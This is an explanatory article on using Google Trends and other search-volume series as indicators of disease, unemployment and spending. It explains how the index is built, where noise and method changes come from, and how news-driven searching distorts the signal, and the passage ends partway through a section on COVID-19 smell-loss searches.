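# Google Trends and other search-volume series as indicators of real-world events

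## What a search-volume indicator is and how it is judged

A search-volume series is a record over time of how often people search for a word or topic. People often search when they fall ill, lose a job or plan to buy a car, so epidemiologists and economists use such series as indicators of how much illness, unemployment or spending there is. The most familiar series is the Google Trends index, which runs from 0 to 100 and which anyone can download. Researchers use counts of social-media posts and web page visits in much the same way.

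The main attraction of search-volume indicators is speed. Doctors across the United States report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) what share of their visits are for influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning fever with cough or sore throat. According to *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, the CDC publishes these figures one to three weeks late because the clinical records take that long to process and add up. Statisticians also publish many indispensable economic indicators with a lag, as estimates that they then revise several times, according to IZA World of Labor, a reference work on labour economics. A search engine records a query as soon as someone types it, and Google says it can process its sample of searches within minutes of an event.

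### From event to estimate

A head start of a few weeks is worth having only if the searches follow the event closely. Whether they do depends on a chain with five stages:

event → need → query → published series → estimate

IZA World of Labor describes a case in which the chain worked well. An American homeowner runs short of money and cannot make the next mortgage payment (the event). The homeowner has to ask the bank for leeway in a "hardship letter" and wants to see examples (the need), so they type "hardship letter" into Google (the query). Google turns these queries into a weekly index (the published series), which a researcher uses to work out the share of mortgages behind on payments (the estimate). The Mortgage Bankers Association published that share only once a quarter, six weeks late. During the Great Recession, the weekly searches were a somewhat noisy indicator of future delinquencies.

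This probably worked partly because few people have any other reason to type those two words. Most search terms are more ambiguous. People who search for "cold" may not be ill, and people who search for "jobs" include those looking for Steve Jobs and those who have a job but want a better one. Search data also miss some cases, since a person who has had flu before may go to bed without looking anything up.

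A search engine counts searches, not people. IZA World of Labor cites an estimate that 20% of users produce 70% of all searches, so a modest rise could come from a small group searching more. The last step, from series to estimate, relies on a relation that the researcher measured in the past, which can drift as habits change. Google's own advice on reading a spike says only that many users appear to be searching for a topic "for some unspecified reason".

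### Nowcasting, forecasting and event detection

Researchers use these series to make nowcasts and forecasts. A nowcast estimates the present value of something whose official figure is not yet out, and a forecast estimates a future value. Song and Coupé (2022), in *Predicting Chinese consumption series with Baidu*, made both for Chinese car sales, using searches on Baidu, China's most popular search engine. China's statistical bureau publishes each month's sales in the middle of the following month. An estimate of August sales made at the end of August is a nowcast, because the August searches are complete but the newest official figure is July's. An estimate made at the beginning of August is a forecast, because the August searches have yet to happen and the newest official figure is June's. Using the search data reduced the errors by more than 10% for cars and mobile phones, and by more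 than 40% for total retail sales.

Event detection means deciding from a series whether a particular event has happened. In *Detecting Disease Outbreaks in Mass Gatherings Using Internet Data*, Yom-Tov, Borsa and colleagues (2014) tried this on nine British music festivals and the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. They collected the tweets and Bing searches of people who had mentioned an event at least twice, from 30 days before it to 30 days after. They looked for symptom words that became unusually common afterwards, using a large set of randomly chosen non-symptom words to estimate how big a rise chance could produce. A symptom stood out at two of the nine festivals, including cough after Wakestock. They had no health-authority records for comparison, so it is unknown whether those two alarms were right or whether the other seven festivals were free of outbreaks.

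### The work before 2009

Yom-Tov and colleagues trace search-volume indicators to Wagner and colleagues, who in 2001 plotted searches for words such as "cold" and "flu" on the health site WebMD beside measures of infectious disease. The curves looked alike, but nobody measured how closely they matched. A follow-up study counted visits to flu articles on another health site, Healthlink, and found a clear correlation with the CDC's figures. But the visits rose no earlier than those figures, which removes most of the reason for tracking the visits.

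According to Song and Coupé, the first such paper in economics was by Ettredge, Gerdes and Karuga (2005), who tracked six terms that job-seekers were likely to use, including "job search", "resume" and the name of the job site monster.com. They measured the terms' share of all searches for 77 weeks from September 2001. The share rose and fell with the number of unemployed people that the US government later reported. Because they had so few months of data, they did not try to predict figures outside the data used to fit their equations.

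Gunther Eysenbach, a health researcher in Toronto, wanted to do the same for flu, but Google did not share its search data with outsiders. He bought an advertisement instead, as he recalls in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (2009). During the 2004–2005 flu season, Canadians who searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms" saw a notice linking to a page of advice for patients. *Social media*, a later review of outbreak surveillance, reproduces its text: "Do you have the flu? Fever, Chest discomfort, Weakness, Aches, Headache, Cough?" Google tells advertisers how often people see and click their advertisements, and Eysenbach used those counts as his data. Yom-Tov and colleagues report correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 between the clicks and laboratory figures for flu, with clicks matching the cases reported one week later more closely. Clicks also did better than searches, plausibly because someone who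 clicks on a question about their own symptoms has a narrower purpose than someone who types "flu". Eysenbach had earlier tried and failed to pick up the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, apparently because the method was not sensitive enough.

Researchers began using real search logs when Yahoo researchers joined the work. In *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance* (2008), Polgreen, Chen and colleagues took four years of US Yahoo searches containing "flu" or "influenza". They excluded searches about bird flu or a pandemic, and in a second version also those about vaccination, then divided the rest by all US searches. They fitted a linear equation that used one week's searches to predict what share of laboratory specimens would test positive for flu some weeks later. The fit was best one week ahead, where the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in positive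 tests, and nearly as good three weeks ahead, at 44%. For deaths from pneumonia and flu, the fit was best five weeks ahead, at 42%. The longer lead for deaths makes medical sense, since deaths peak some weeks after infections.

These are moderate fits, and they varied a lot by place. At two weeks' lead, the equation accounted for 57% of the variation in one group of southern states and 17% in the Mid-Atlantic. Besides the searches, the equation contained only a time trend. Without a term for the latest laboratory results, it could not show whether the searches added any information to those results. Polgreen and colleagues also worried that news coverage would drive searches, but expected such bursts to be short and easy to spot. Google soon applied the idea on a far larger scale in Google Flu Trends.

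### The main kinds of series

Eysenbach distinguishes demand for information, which shows up in what people search for, from supply, which is what they publish. Four of the common series reflect demand.

- The Google Trends index gives the share of a sample of Google searches that a term receives, scaled so that the highest point in the chosen window is 100.
- The Baidu Index is a weighted measure of searches on Baidu. Song and Coupé treat it as an absolute count and add keywords together on that basis, but *Pandemic-Associated Shifts and Spatial Inequality in Public Attention to Pulmonary Function Testing* points out that it is no such thing, and that Baidu keeps the formula secret.
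- Yandex's *Wordstat*, from the Russian search engine, gives both the number of queries containing a phrase and their percentage of all queries. The monthly and weekly figures go back to January 2018, the daily ones only 60 days.
- Wikipedia page views count how often readers open an article, whatever brought them there. Wikimedia, which runs the site, supplies them from July 2015 with a delay of about a day and separates human readers from known robots, but gives Wikimedia totals by country only for all its sites together.
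- Counts of posts, such as tweets containing "I have fever", belong to the supply side. They come with a sentence that a researcher can read, but only from people willing to tell others.

The choice between search engines matters most where one of them has few users. *Data mining from web search queries* (2014) compared Google and Baidu search volumes for Chinese universities and companies and found them highly correlated, but Google had data for fewer of the names because fewer people in China used it. Google became unavailable in mainland China in 2014, and Song and Coupé later found that Google Trends did not improve their estimates of Chinese sales.

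### Ground truth and measures of error

Researchers judge an indicator by comparing it with a trusted measurement, called the ground truth, which is itself always imperfect. For example, influenza-like illness (ILI) is a set of symptoms that several viruses can cause. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared the CDC's ILI series with its laboratory tests for the flu virus and found a correlation of 0.85. An indicator could therefore match ILI perfectly and still be a somewhat inaccurate measure of flu.

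Correlation is the score that papers quote most. For an indicator $x$ and a ground truth $y$, measured over the same weeks, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line. The bottom of the fraction divides out the size of the swings in each series, so correlation is blind to scale. Mean absolute error is not: it is the average gap between estimate and truth, ignoring the sign, in the units of the thing itself.

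The table uses six weeks of invented flu data to show how far apart the two scores can be. The bottom row is a baseline, a simple estimate made without search data. Here it repeats the latest official figure, which is published one week late (the figure for the week before the table was also 1%).

| ILI, % of doctor visits | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
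| Truth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Estimate from searches | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The estimate from searches has a correlation of 1 with the truth, but it is double the true value every week, so its mean absolute error is 2.8 percentage points. The baseline has a correlation of only 0.55, but its mean absolute error is 1.2 points. A hospital deciding how many beds to set aside in week 4 would do better with the baseline, which is last week's number.

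Baselines of this kind are hard to beat because most of the things people want to estimate change slowly. In 2005, Ettredge and colleagues found that their best search measure lost its statistical significance when they added the previous month's unemployment to their equations. They thought this might be because unemployment had barely changed in those months, staying between 8.0 and 8.7 million people. That is a fair point, but it also means that their study had not tested the search measure against large changes in unemployment.

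Halving the estimates in the table would remove their error entirely. But a researcher has to learn the correction factor from past weeks, and the right factor may change. This is why an out-of-sample test, on data not used to build the model, counts for more than a good fit. Suppose a researcher learns from weeks 1 to 3 that the raw estimate is twice the true value, and halves it from then on. The error over those three weeks is zero. Suppose press coverage then sets more people searching, so that from week 4 the raw estimate is three times the true value. The halved estimates for weeks 4 to 6 are 7.5, 4.5 and 3, with a mean absolute error of 1.7 points, against 1.3 for the baseline, even though their correlation with the true values is still exactly 1.

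Event detection needs different scores because each answer is yes or no. For example, suppose a system monitors for outbreaks over 100 weeks, and outbreaks occur in 10 of them. The system raises an alarm in 12 weeks, including 8 of the 10 outbreak weeks.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real events that the system catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
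- The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet weeks with an alarm: 4 of 90, or about 4%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the event is. If the same system runs for 1,000 weeks and still only 10 of them are outbreak weeks, recall and the false-alarm rate can stay the same, but the 990 quiet weeks now produce 44 false alarms. Precision drops to 15%, and a health officer who acts on every alarm will be wrong about six times out of seven.

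## How Google Trends turns searches into an index

Google publishes the Google Trends index instead of search counts, and calculates a new index for each request from a random sample of searches. This keeps the tool fast and protects users' privacy, but it means the index can fall while searches rise, and two people who request the same series on different days can get different numbers.

### From search log to index

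Google keeps the exact procedure to itself. Its help pages and training material describe roughly these steps:

1. Google draws a random sample of searches, because the full log would take too long to process.
2. It removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, queries with apostrophes or other special characters, and searches made by its own products, such as the AI-written summaries in its search results.
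3. For each point in time, it divides the searches for the term by all searches in the same place and period.
4. It divides each of these shares by the largest one in the window, multiplies by 100 and rounds to a whole number.
5. It shows 0 wherever too few people searched for the term, and adds small random fluctuations for privacy.

The size of the sample is uncertain. Silk's *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy* puts it at about 10% of all searches but gives no source. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons report in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* that Google does not disclose the size, and that they got no reply when they asked about the sampling procedure. In rare cases, Google also knowingly leaves automated searches in the data instead of filtering them out, so that whoever sends them does not learn that Google has spotted them.

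If $k_t$ of the $n_t$ sampled searches at time $t$ are for the term, the index is

$$I_t = \text{round}\left(100 \times \frac{k_t / n_t}{\max_s \,(k_s / n_s)}\right)$$

where $s$ runs over all the points in the window. Google News Initiative, the company's training programme for journalists, describes the same division by the highest point. The table works through an invented example, ignoring sampling for the moment.

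| | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index after week 2 | Index after week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 100 | 20 |
| Week 2 | 1,200 | 1,500,000 | 0.08% | 80 | 16 |
| Week 3 | 6,000 | 1,200,000 | 0.50% | – | 100 |

Between weeks 1 and 2, searches for the term rose by 20%, but all searches rose by 50%, so the index fell from 100 to 80. In week 3, the term's share of all searches jumped to 0.5%. That week became the new 100, and the index for the first two weeks dropped to 20 and 16, although the searches in those weeks had not changed. The ratio between them was still 0.8. Ratios within one download are informative, but the level of the index means little on its own.

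The index can differ widely from the number of searches. In *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues compared the index with search counts from Google's advertising data for three German words during 2019. The levels had a rank correlation of 0.79, but the changes were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. The comparison covered only three words, and the search counts came through a commercial tool that may have errors. Still, researchers should not assume that the index shows whether more people searched this month than last.

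Rounding matters most after a big peak. Suppose the peak is so high that the unrounded index in quiet weeks is 0.6. If interest then doubles to 1.2, the published index stays at 1. Rounding can also hide changes when a user compares several terms in one graph, because the terms share one scale and a popular term can push the others down to 0 or 1.

A zero may mean that people searched, but too rarely to reach Google's threshold. Google keeps the threshold secret, and small places and short time intervals fall below it most often. The noise Google adds for privacy causes the opposite error, a spike where there were no searches. After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, social-media users shared graphs that seemed to show people in Israel, Iran and the United States searching for one attacker's name beforehand. Google told Silk that such spikes may not reflect any searches.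 For a name that almost nobody has searched for, the highest point in the window may be pure noise, which is then scaled to 100.

The longer the time window a user requests, the coarser the data. According to Hölzl and colleagues, Google Trends gives values by the minute for the past four hours, by the hour for windows of up to seven days, by the day for up to about nine months, by the week for up to five years and by the month for anything longer. Windows of up to seven days use the local time of the user's browser, while windows of 30 days or more use Coordinated Universal Time. Researchers in Berlin and New York who download the same hourly data will therefore see a surge at different clock times, which matters when matching searches to an event that lasted minutes.

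### Search terms and topics

Users can request a series for a search term or a topic. A search term matches the words as typed. It covers queries that contain those words in any order, alone or with other words, according to Djorno, Santillana and Yang in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025). A series for "flu" therefore includes "flu symptoms", "flu shot" and "bird flu". Users can narrow the match by specifying an exact phrase or excluding a word, or widen it with a plus sign, which means "or". They can also restrict the series to a category such as health.

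A topic is a group of searches that Google has judged to be about the same thing, including misspellings, acronyms and translations. In Belgium, the term "flu" would miss people who type "grippe" or "griep", but the topic should include them. A topic can also separate different meanings of the same word. Hölzl and colleagues note that many American searches containing "God" are for the video game *God of War*, although the term's popularity in an area still correlates well with how religious the area is.

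Nobody outside Google knows which searches a topic contains, or whether the list has changed over the years. When Hölzl and colleagues put a topic and the matching search term in the same graph, the topic was sometimes lower, which should be impossible if the topic includes every search for the term. Topics are probably better for comparing countries with different languages, but a search term is easier to defend when the exact wording matters, as it did with "hardship letter".

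### Why two draws differ

A draw is one download of a series, based on one random sample. Suppose that a sample contains 10 searches for a term in an average week. The actual number will vary by chance from sample to sample, and for a rare term the variance of such a count is about equal to its mean. With an expected count of $m$, the noise as a fraction of the true value is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}}{m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

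The noise is about 32% for $m = 10$ and about 3% for $m = 1{,}000$. Averaging $d$ independent draws has the same effect as using a sample $d$ times as large, so the noise becomes $1/\sqrt{md}$. For $m = 10$, averaging 16 draws reduces the noise to about 8%, and averaging 40 reduces it to 5%.

Scaling spreads noise in the peak week to every other week. If the peak week should have had 10 searches in the sample but happens to have 13, every other value comes out 23% too low. Peaks are prone to this error because the highest of many noisy values is often one that chance has pushed up.

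Independent draws also take time to collect. Djorno and colleagues explain that Google stores each result for 24 hours and takes a new sample at midnight Coordinated Universal Time. Collecting 16 draws therefore takes about 16 days. A flu nowcast comes out one to three weeks before the official figures, and waiting for the draws would use up most of that lead, so averaging is much more practical for studies of the past. Averaging may not remove the privacy noise, since Google does not say whether it adds new noise to each sample.

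Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, measured how much draws differ for "GDP Growth", using ten years of data. The correlations between three draws were between 0.50 and 0.56 for Brazil, where one draw peaked on a different date from the other two, and between 0.52 and 0.66 for the United States. When they compared two averages of seven draws each, with no draws in common, the correlation rose to 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States. These results are close to the values of about 0.89 and 0.91 that the standard formula for the reliability of an average predicts if the noise in each draw is independent.

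They also tested whether noisy draws lead researchers to pick the wrong search terms. They built artificial outcomes from five of 20 economic terms, then used the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, to identify those five. It selected correctly 51% to 68% of the time with single draws and 65% to 76% with averages. This probably overstates the benefit of averaging somewhat, because in the single-draw case they built the outcomes from a noisy draw as well, whereas real unemployment does not depend on which sample Google took.

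For their test on real data, they used pandemic-related searches to nowcast severe respiratory illness in Brazil in 2020. They fitted the model on data from February to May and tested it on data from June onward. They measured its accuracy by root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Root mean squared error | Average of eight draws | Best single draw | Typical single draw | Worst single draw |
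|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per day | 889 | 901 | 1,058 | 1,341 |
| New deaths per day | 149 | 144 | 159 | 175 |

For deaths, one draw did slightly better than the average, but nobody could have known in advance which one would. An unlucky draw raised the error for cases by half. Medeiros and Pires did not compare any of these models with a baseline, so the results show the value of averaging, not of the search data.

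Behnen and colleagues ran a broader experiment in 2020. They had noticed that the index for "kurzarbeit" (short-time work, a German scheme that subsidises reduced hours) on a single day could show a rising or falling trend depending on when they requested it. Google told them that such deviations should be marginal and occur only for rarely searched terms. The researchers requested the index for three words in Germany repeatedly over several weeks. The next table gives the average spread between repeated requests, as a percentage of the mean value.

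| Interval between data points | "Sofa" (about 200,000 searches a month) | "Dachdecker", roofer (about 40,000) | "Kurzarbeit" (about 21,000 to 27,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 87% | 33% | 38% |
| Day | 6% | 13% | 34% |
| Week | 2% | 5% | 75% |
| Month | 2% | 2% | 101% |

The daily, weekly and monthly figures for "sofa" and "dachdecker" fit sampling theory, which predicts less noise when each data point covers more searches. "Kurzarbeit" shows the opposite pattern because hardly anyone searched for the word before the pandemic, so the earlier values are close to zero in any window that includes spring 2020. The largest spread for a single month was 889%, which is the result if 78 requests return 0 and one returns 1. A researcher studying the peak can ignore this noise, but one studying short-time work before 2020 should choose a window that ends before spring 2020.

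For each of three days in April 2020, all 35 requests for hourly data on "sofa" returned 0 for every hour, even though Germans searched for this word far more often than for the other two. This looks like a fault in the service rather than an effect of sampling. Across all the words, search volume accounted for only a quarter to a half of the inconsistencies, so Google's explanation was at best incomplete.

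Behnen and colleagues also tested statistically whether the values in pairs of draws came from the same distribution, and up to 35% of the pairs failed. They concluded that many samples were not representative, but this goes a bit too far. The test does not account for dates and is sensitive to differences in overall level, and two draws can differ in level just because Google scaled them to different peaks.

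Cebrián and Domenech (2023), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, also found measurement errors too large to ignore. Djorno and colleagues report that in 2024 the pair simulated how Google produces the data and proposed a measure of how many samples a researcher needs for a consistent series. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social-science studies that used Google Trends and found that the large majority did not consider whether their data were reliable across samples.

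### Joining short windows into a long daily series

Google supplies daily values for only about nine months at a time, so a researcher who wants five years of daily data has to combine several windows. Each window has its own peak and therefore its own scale. Researchers usually let the windows overlap and use the shared days to convert one scale to the other.

Suppose two windows both include September, and the index averages 40 for that month in the earlier window and 50 in the later one. Multiplying every value in the later window by 40/50, or 0.8, puts it on the earlier window's scale. The researcher then joins the next window to the rescaled one in the same way.

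An error in one join affects every value after it. TechWyse's *Why Google Trends Data Can Mislead Machine Learning Models* warns against anchoring the scale to a single overlapping day. If noise pushes the earlier window up from 40 to 44 on that day while the later one shows 50, the conversion factor becomes 0.88 and all later values come out 10% too high. If each daily value has independent noise of 20%, a factor based on one day has an error of about 28%, since both windows contribute noise, while a factor based on 30 days has an error of about 5%.

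These errors accumulate with each join. Five years of daily data from nine-month windows with one-month overlaps require eight windows and seven joins. If each join has an independent error of 5%, the last window will typically be off by about 13% relative to the first ($5\% \times \sqrt{7}$). This drift can look like a slow rise or fall in public interest. Rounding makes the problem worse for terms with low values in the overlap, because an index of 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. If the overlap is all zeros, it gives no conversion factor.

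Researchers can check the stitched daily series against monthly values, which Google supplies for the whole period in one request and on one scale. They can average the daily series by month, compare it with the monthly values, and rescale any stretch that has drifted.

### When Google changes its method

Google marks some changes of method with notes on its graphs. In 2011 it improved how it assigns searches to places, and on 1 January of both 2016 and 2022 it made what it calls "an improvement to our data collection system". It gives no further details. The 2011 change matters most for regional and city series. It may have affected national series less, though nobody outside Google can check this.

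The 2022 change had a visible effect in a related data feed for health researchers. Djorno and colleagues cite Myburgh, who found that search volumes in that feed were higher after January 2022 than before and that the two periods are not directly comparable. The Omicron wave of COVID-19 also peaked that month, when many people really were searching for symptoms. For illness terms, fitting a model across the break could easily mix up the effect of the change with a real increase in searches.

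Google does not mark every change. Djorno and colleagues downloaded US national and state series for the same 161 flu-related keywords every two weeks in early 2024. On 11 February, 64% of all values were zero. Two weeks later the figure was 84%, and by late April it was 87%. Two new weeks of data cannot raise the share of zeros in a series covering many years by 20 percentage points, so values for past years must have changed too. A model built on the January version of these series would have received different inputs by March, even for the same past weeks. Changes in what people search for and how they search add to this problem and affect the relation between searches and real events more directly.

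### Cleaning the series before use

Djorno and colleagues tried to correct these defects statistically. They collected about 500 flu-related terms for each state, covering symptoms, medicines and types of flu, and processed them in three steps.

The first step deals with zeros. They kept the 814 series in which at most 30% of values were zero and discarded those with more than 99%. They sorted the remaining 8,841 into 341 groups of series that rose and fell together, then used the plus sign to request each group from Google as a single query. In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96%, 63% and 86% zeros, while the combined query had 40%. Downloading the three series separately and adding them up would have left 60% zeros, because Google would already have suppressed the small values. A combined query can pass the privacy threshold even when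 none of its parts does, and it has less sampling noise because it covers more searches.

In the second step, Djorno and colleagues smoothed only the 622 noisiest of their 1,155 remaining series. They fitted a smooth curve to a moving window of recent weeks and used its value for the latest week. Unlike many other smoothing methods, this uses no data from later weeks. A forecaster would not have had those data at the time, so tests of methods that use them can look better than real forecasts would be.

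The third step removes long-term trends. Depending on the result of a statistical test, it subtracts a straight line or a curve, or replaces each value with its change from the previous week. The lines and curves are estimated from the earlier part of the data and applied to the later part.

They tested the result on flu hospital admissions from October 2022 to April 2024, forecasting one week ahead. Their baseline predicted each week's change in admissions from the previous change and the previous forecast error. They then added as many as 35 search series to it. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the baseline, so values below 1 are improvements.

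| Search data in the model | United States | Average across states |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data made the forecasts worse than using no search data. Grouping accounted for most of the improvement, and detrending added little. Overfitting may explain part of the harm from the raw data, since the model had only 104 weeks to learn weights for up to 35 noisy series.

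The 58% reduction in error reported for the country as a whole is in squared error. In ordinary units, it is closer to 35%, and the reduction for the states shrinks from 24% to about 13%. The national result is also based on only 80 weekly forecasts. The difference between the national forecasts with and without search data was not significant in one statistical test ($p = 0.37$) and barely significant in another ($p = 0.044$). The evidence from the states is much stronger: the cleaned data helped in 88% of them, and the pooled difference was highly significant. This was a retrospective test in one country, on a disease with well-known symptoms and seasons, so it is unclear how much the same steps would help with other subjects, such as unemployment.

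### The Trends API and GoogleTrendArchive

For years, researchers automated their downloads with unofficial tools such as pytrends, which its developers archived in April 2025. On 24 July that year, Google (2025) announced the Google Trends API, an official interface for programs. Its main difference from the website is that it does not rescale each request to 100. Values from separate requests share a common scale, so users can add new weeks to an old series or compare dozens of terms without stitching requests together. The values are still relative, not counts of searches.

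The API covers a rolling window of 1,800 days, ending two days before the present, with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly values. Five years of daily data on a single scale would remove the errors that accumulate when users join shorter series. As of December 2026, the window starts almost exactly at the January 2022 change of method, so users avoid that break but have no earlier data. Google has not said that the API uses a larger sample, so users should still expect noise in rare terms.

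Few people can use the Google Trends API. Google began admitting testers around mid-September 2025, starting with a very small group, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Begin Approving The First Google Trends API Applications*. *Explaining Google Trends* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the API was still in alpha in August 2026, open only by application and with no date for general release. Google gives priority to developers who already have a use in mind and can start soon. Most researchers therefore still depend on the website and its 0 to 100 scale.

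Google also runs a page called Trending Now, which lists queries that are currently surging above what Google's forecasting system expected. Users do not have to choose a term in advance, so the page is attractive for detecting events that nobody thought to look for. But Google keeps the lists for only seven days. In *GoogleTrendArchive*, Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved them every day from 28 November 2024 to 3 January 2026, for 125 countries and many of their regions. For each of its 7.6 million surges, the archive gives the start and end times, the different queries that people typed, and a rough number of searches such as "500+" or "100K+".

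The index never provides those rough numbers. However, the archive does not contain the index itself, and it has gaps totaling about 14 days, mostly in September 2025. The end time is an estimate for 15% of the surges. More fundamentally, the archive records only what Google's system flagged. Half of the surges lasted less than about three hours, and an illness that spreads over several weeks might raise searches too gradually to appear.

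## Why searches rise: illness, news and rumour

Even a perfectly measured series leaves open why people searched. Someone who types "plague" may have a fever, but may also have just read a headline or need to write a school essay on the Black Death. The volume for a word adds all of these searches together:

$$S_t = B_t + aE_t + bN_t$$

$S_t$ is the share of searches for the word in week $t$, before Google scales it to 100. $B_t$ is the background level of searching in an ordinary year, which often rises and falls with the seasons. $E_t$ is the number of people the event affects, each of whom adds $a$ searches on average. $N_t$ is the amount of news and talk about the subject, each unit of which adds $b$ searches. The last term, $bN_t$, is news-driven searching, which is prompted by coverage or rumour rather than the searcher's own experience of the event.

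Researchers want to know $E_t$ but see only $S_t$. Suppose a word normally gets 10 searches per million but gets 50 one week. The extra 40 could come from sick people, from healthy people who saw a television report, or from both. More weeks of data do not help, because each week adds one observation and two new unknowns, $E_t$ and $N_t$.

The problem gets worse when news follows illness, as it usually does. Suppose that $N_t = cE_t + M_t$, where $c$ is the coverage that each case attracts and $M_t$ is coverage unrelated to local cases, such as reports of an outbreak abroad. Substituting this into the first equation gives

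$$S_t = B_t + (a + bc)E_t + bM_t$$

Comparing past searches with past cases gives a researcher the total number of searches per case, $a + bc$, but not the share that comes from the news. In an invented example, each case leads to $a = 1$ search directly and $c = 1.5$ units of news coverage, and each unit of coverage leads to $b = 2$ searches. Each case then brings 4 searches, 3 of them through the news, so the researcher estimates cases by dividing the excess searches by 4. If coverage later stops and $c$ falls to zero, each case brings only 1 search, and the indicator shows a quarter of the real number of cases. If an outbreak abroad adds 20 units of coverage, searches rise by 40 and the indicator overstates local cases by 10. News coverage is one suspected reason why Google Flu Trends overestimated the 2012–13 flu season.

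### Searches and hospital records in Parma

Cervellin, Comelli and Lippi (2017), in *Is Google Trends a reliable tool for digital epidemiology?*, looked for both kinds of failure in the Italian province of Parma. They chose three conditions that the local newspaper had not written about and compared searches for them with visits to their own emergency department. They then compared official case numbers with searches for three diseases that the press had covered heavily.

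Visits for renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, rose from May to August and peaked in July. Visits for nosebleeds peaked in December and January. The searches had no such seasonal pattern and varied differently from year to year. There was no news coverage to explain this, so the more likely cause is noise. Parma has about 438,000 inhabitants, and few of them can have searched for "colica renale" in any given month. The comparison is also somewhat unreliable, because the methods section gives the years for renal colic as 2002 to 2010, while the caption of the graph gives 2007 to 2016.

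Searches for "mushroom" ("funghi") followed mushroom poisonings closely through the year, but searches for "mushroom poisoning" did not. Cervellin and colleagues think that most people who searched for mushrooms wanted to pick or cook them. If so, searches and poisonings match only because both depend on the mushroom season. Such a series would reproduce the pattern of an average year quite well, but could easily fail to show poisonings from a batch of toxic mushrooms sold at a market in March, outside the season.

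The heavily covered diseases failed in the opposite way:

- Italy recorded about 190 cases of meningococcal meningitis a year from 2011 to 2016, with little change. Searches in Parma peaked anyway in 2016, when meningitis was the health topic that Italian newspapers covered most.
- Legionella, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, infected 41 people in the province in September and October 2016. Searches peaked in the weeks when local newspapers ran most of their articles. They had also peaked in February, after reports of a single case in a small village.
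- Nobody in northern Italy caught Ebola in 2014, but searches peaked in August and October, when the press was covering the African epidemic most.

The autumn peak in Legionella searches coincided with a real outbreak, so an alarm based on searches would have been correct but useless, because newspapers had already reported the story. Cervellin and colleagues judged the matches from monthly graphs without a statistical test, but no test is needed for Ebola because $E_t$ was zero all year.

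### Announcements and awareness days

Researchers can sometimes measure news-driven searching almost in isolation. At a White House press conference on 22 September 2025, officials promoted leucovorin, a form of vitamin B9, as a treatment for autism and warned pregnant women against acetaminophen (Tylenol). *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how Yale researchers studied the aftermath. Using daily Google searches from 28 July to 10 October, they estimated how many searches there would have been in the two weeks after the press conference if it had not happened, and compared this with the actual number.

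| Searches for | Rise above the expected level | Extra searches |
|---|---|---|
| Leucovorin | 378.7% | nearly 1.2 million |
| Acetaminophen | 186.8% | nearly 11.7 million |
| Acetaminophen with autism or pregnancy | 1,322.4% | – |

The percentages imply that the press conference roughly tripled searches for acetaminophen, from the usual 6 million or so in two weeks to 18 million. People usually look up the drug because of headaches and fevers, which cannot have increased that much overnight.

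The extra searches had a different meaning for each drug. According to CIDRAP, prescriptions of leucovorin surged after the announcement, while pregnant women used less Tylenol. Using search volume as an indicator of drug use would have correctly suggested a rise for leucovorin, but wrongly suggested one for Tylenol among pregnant women. The search volume for a drug's name doesn't distinguish people who want the drug from people who are afraid of it. Longer queries help a little. The Yale researchers also counted searches that combined leucovorin with words such as "buy" or "order", and these rose by more than 200%.

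News that recurs every year can also produce search peaks that look seasonal. *What Motivates Internet Users to Search for Asperger Syndrome and Autism* examined Spanish searches from 2015 to 2019. Searches for "autism" peaked every year in week 13 or 14, around World Autism Awareness Day on 2 April, so a researcher could subtract this peak as part of the background. That would not have worked for "Asperger", which peaked in the week of International Asperger's Day in 2015, 2016 and 2018, but in week 39 in 2017 and week 48 in 2019.

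### Loss of smell during COVID-19

Loss of smell (anosmia) looked like an ideal search term for tracking COVID-19 in early 2020. Many people with the disease had it, and few others had reason to look it up. The first results were encouraging. Walker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.636 between smell-loss searches and US cases up to 25 March. *Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Using Anosmia and Other COVID-19 Symptomatology* found a correlation of 0.564 over a slightly different period, although searches for fever and shortness of breath correlated more strongly with cases.

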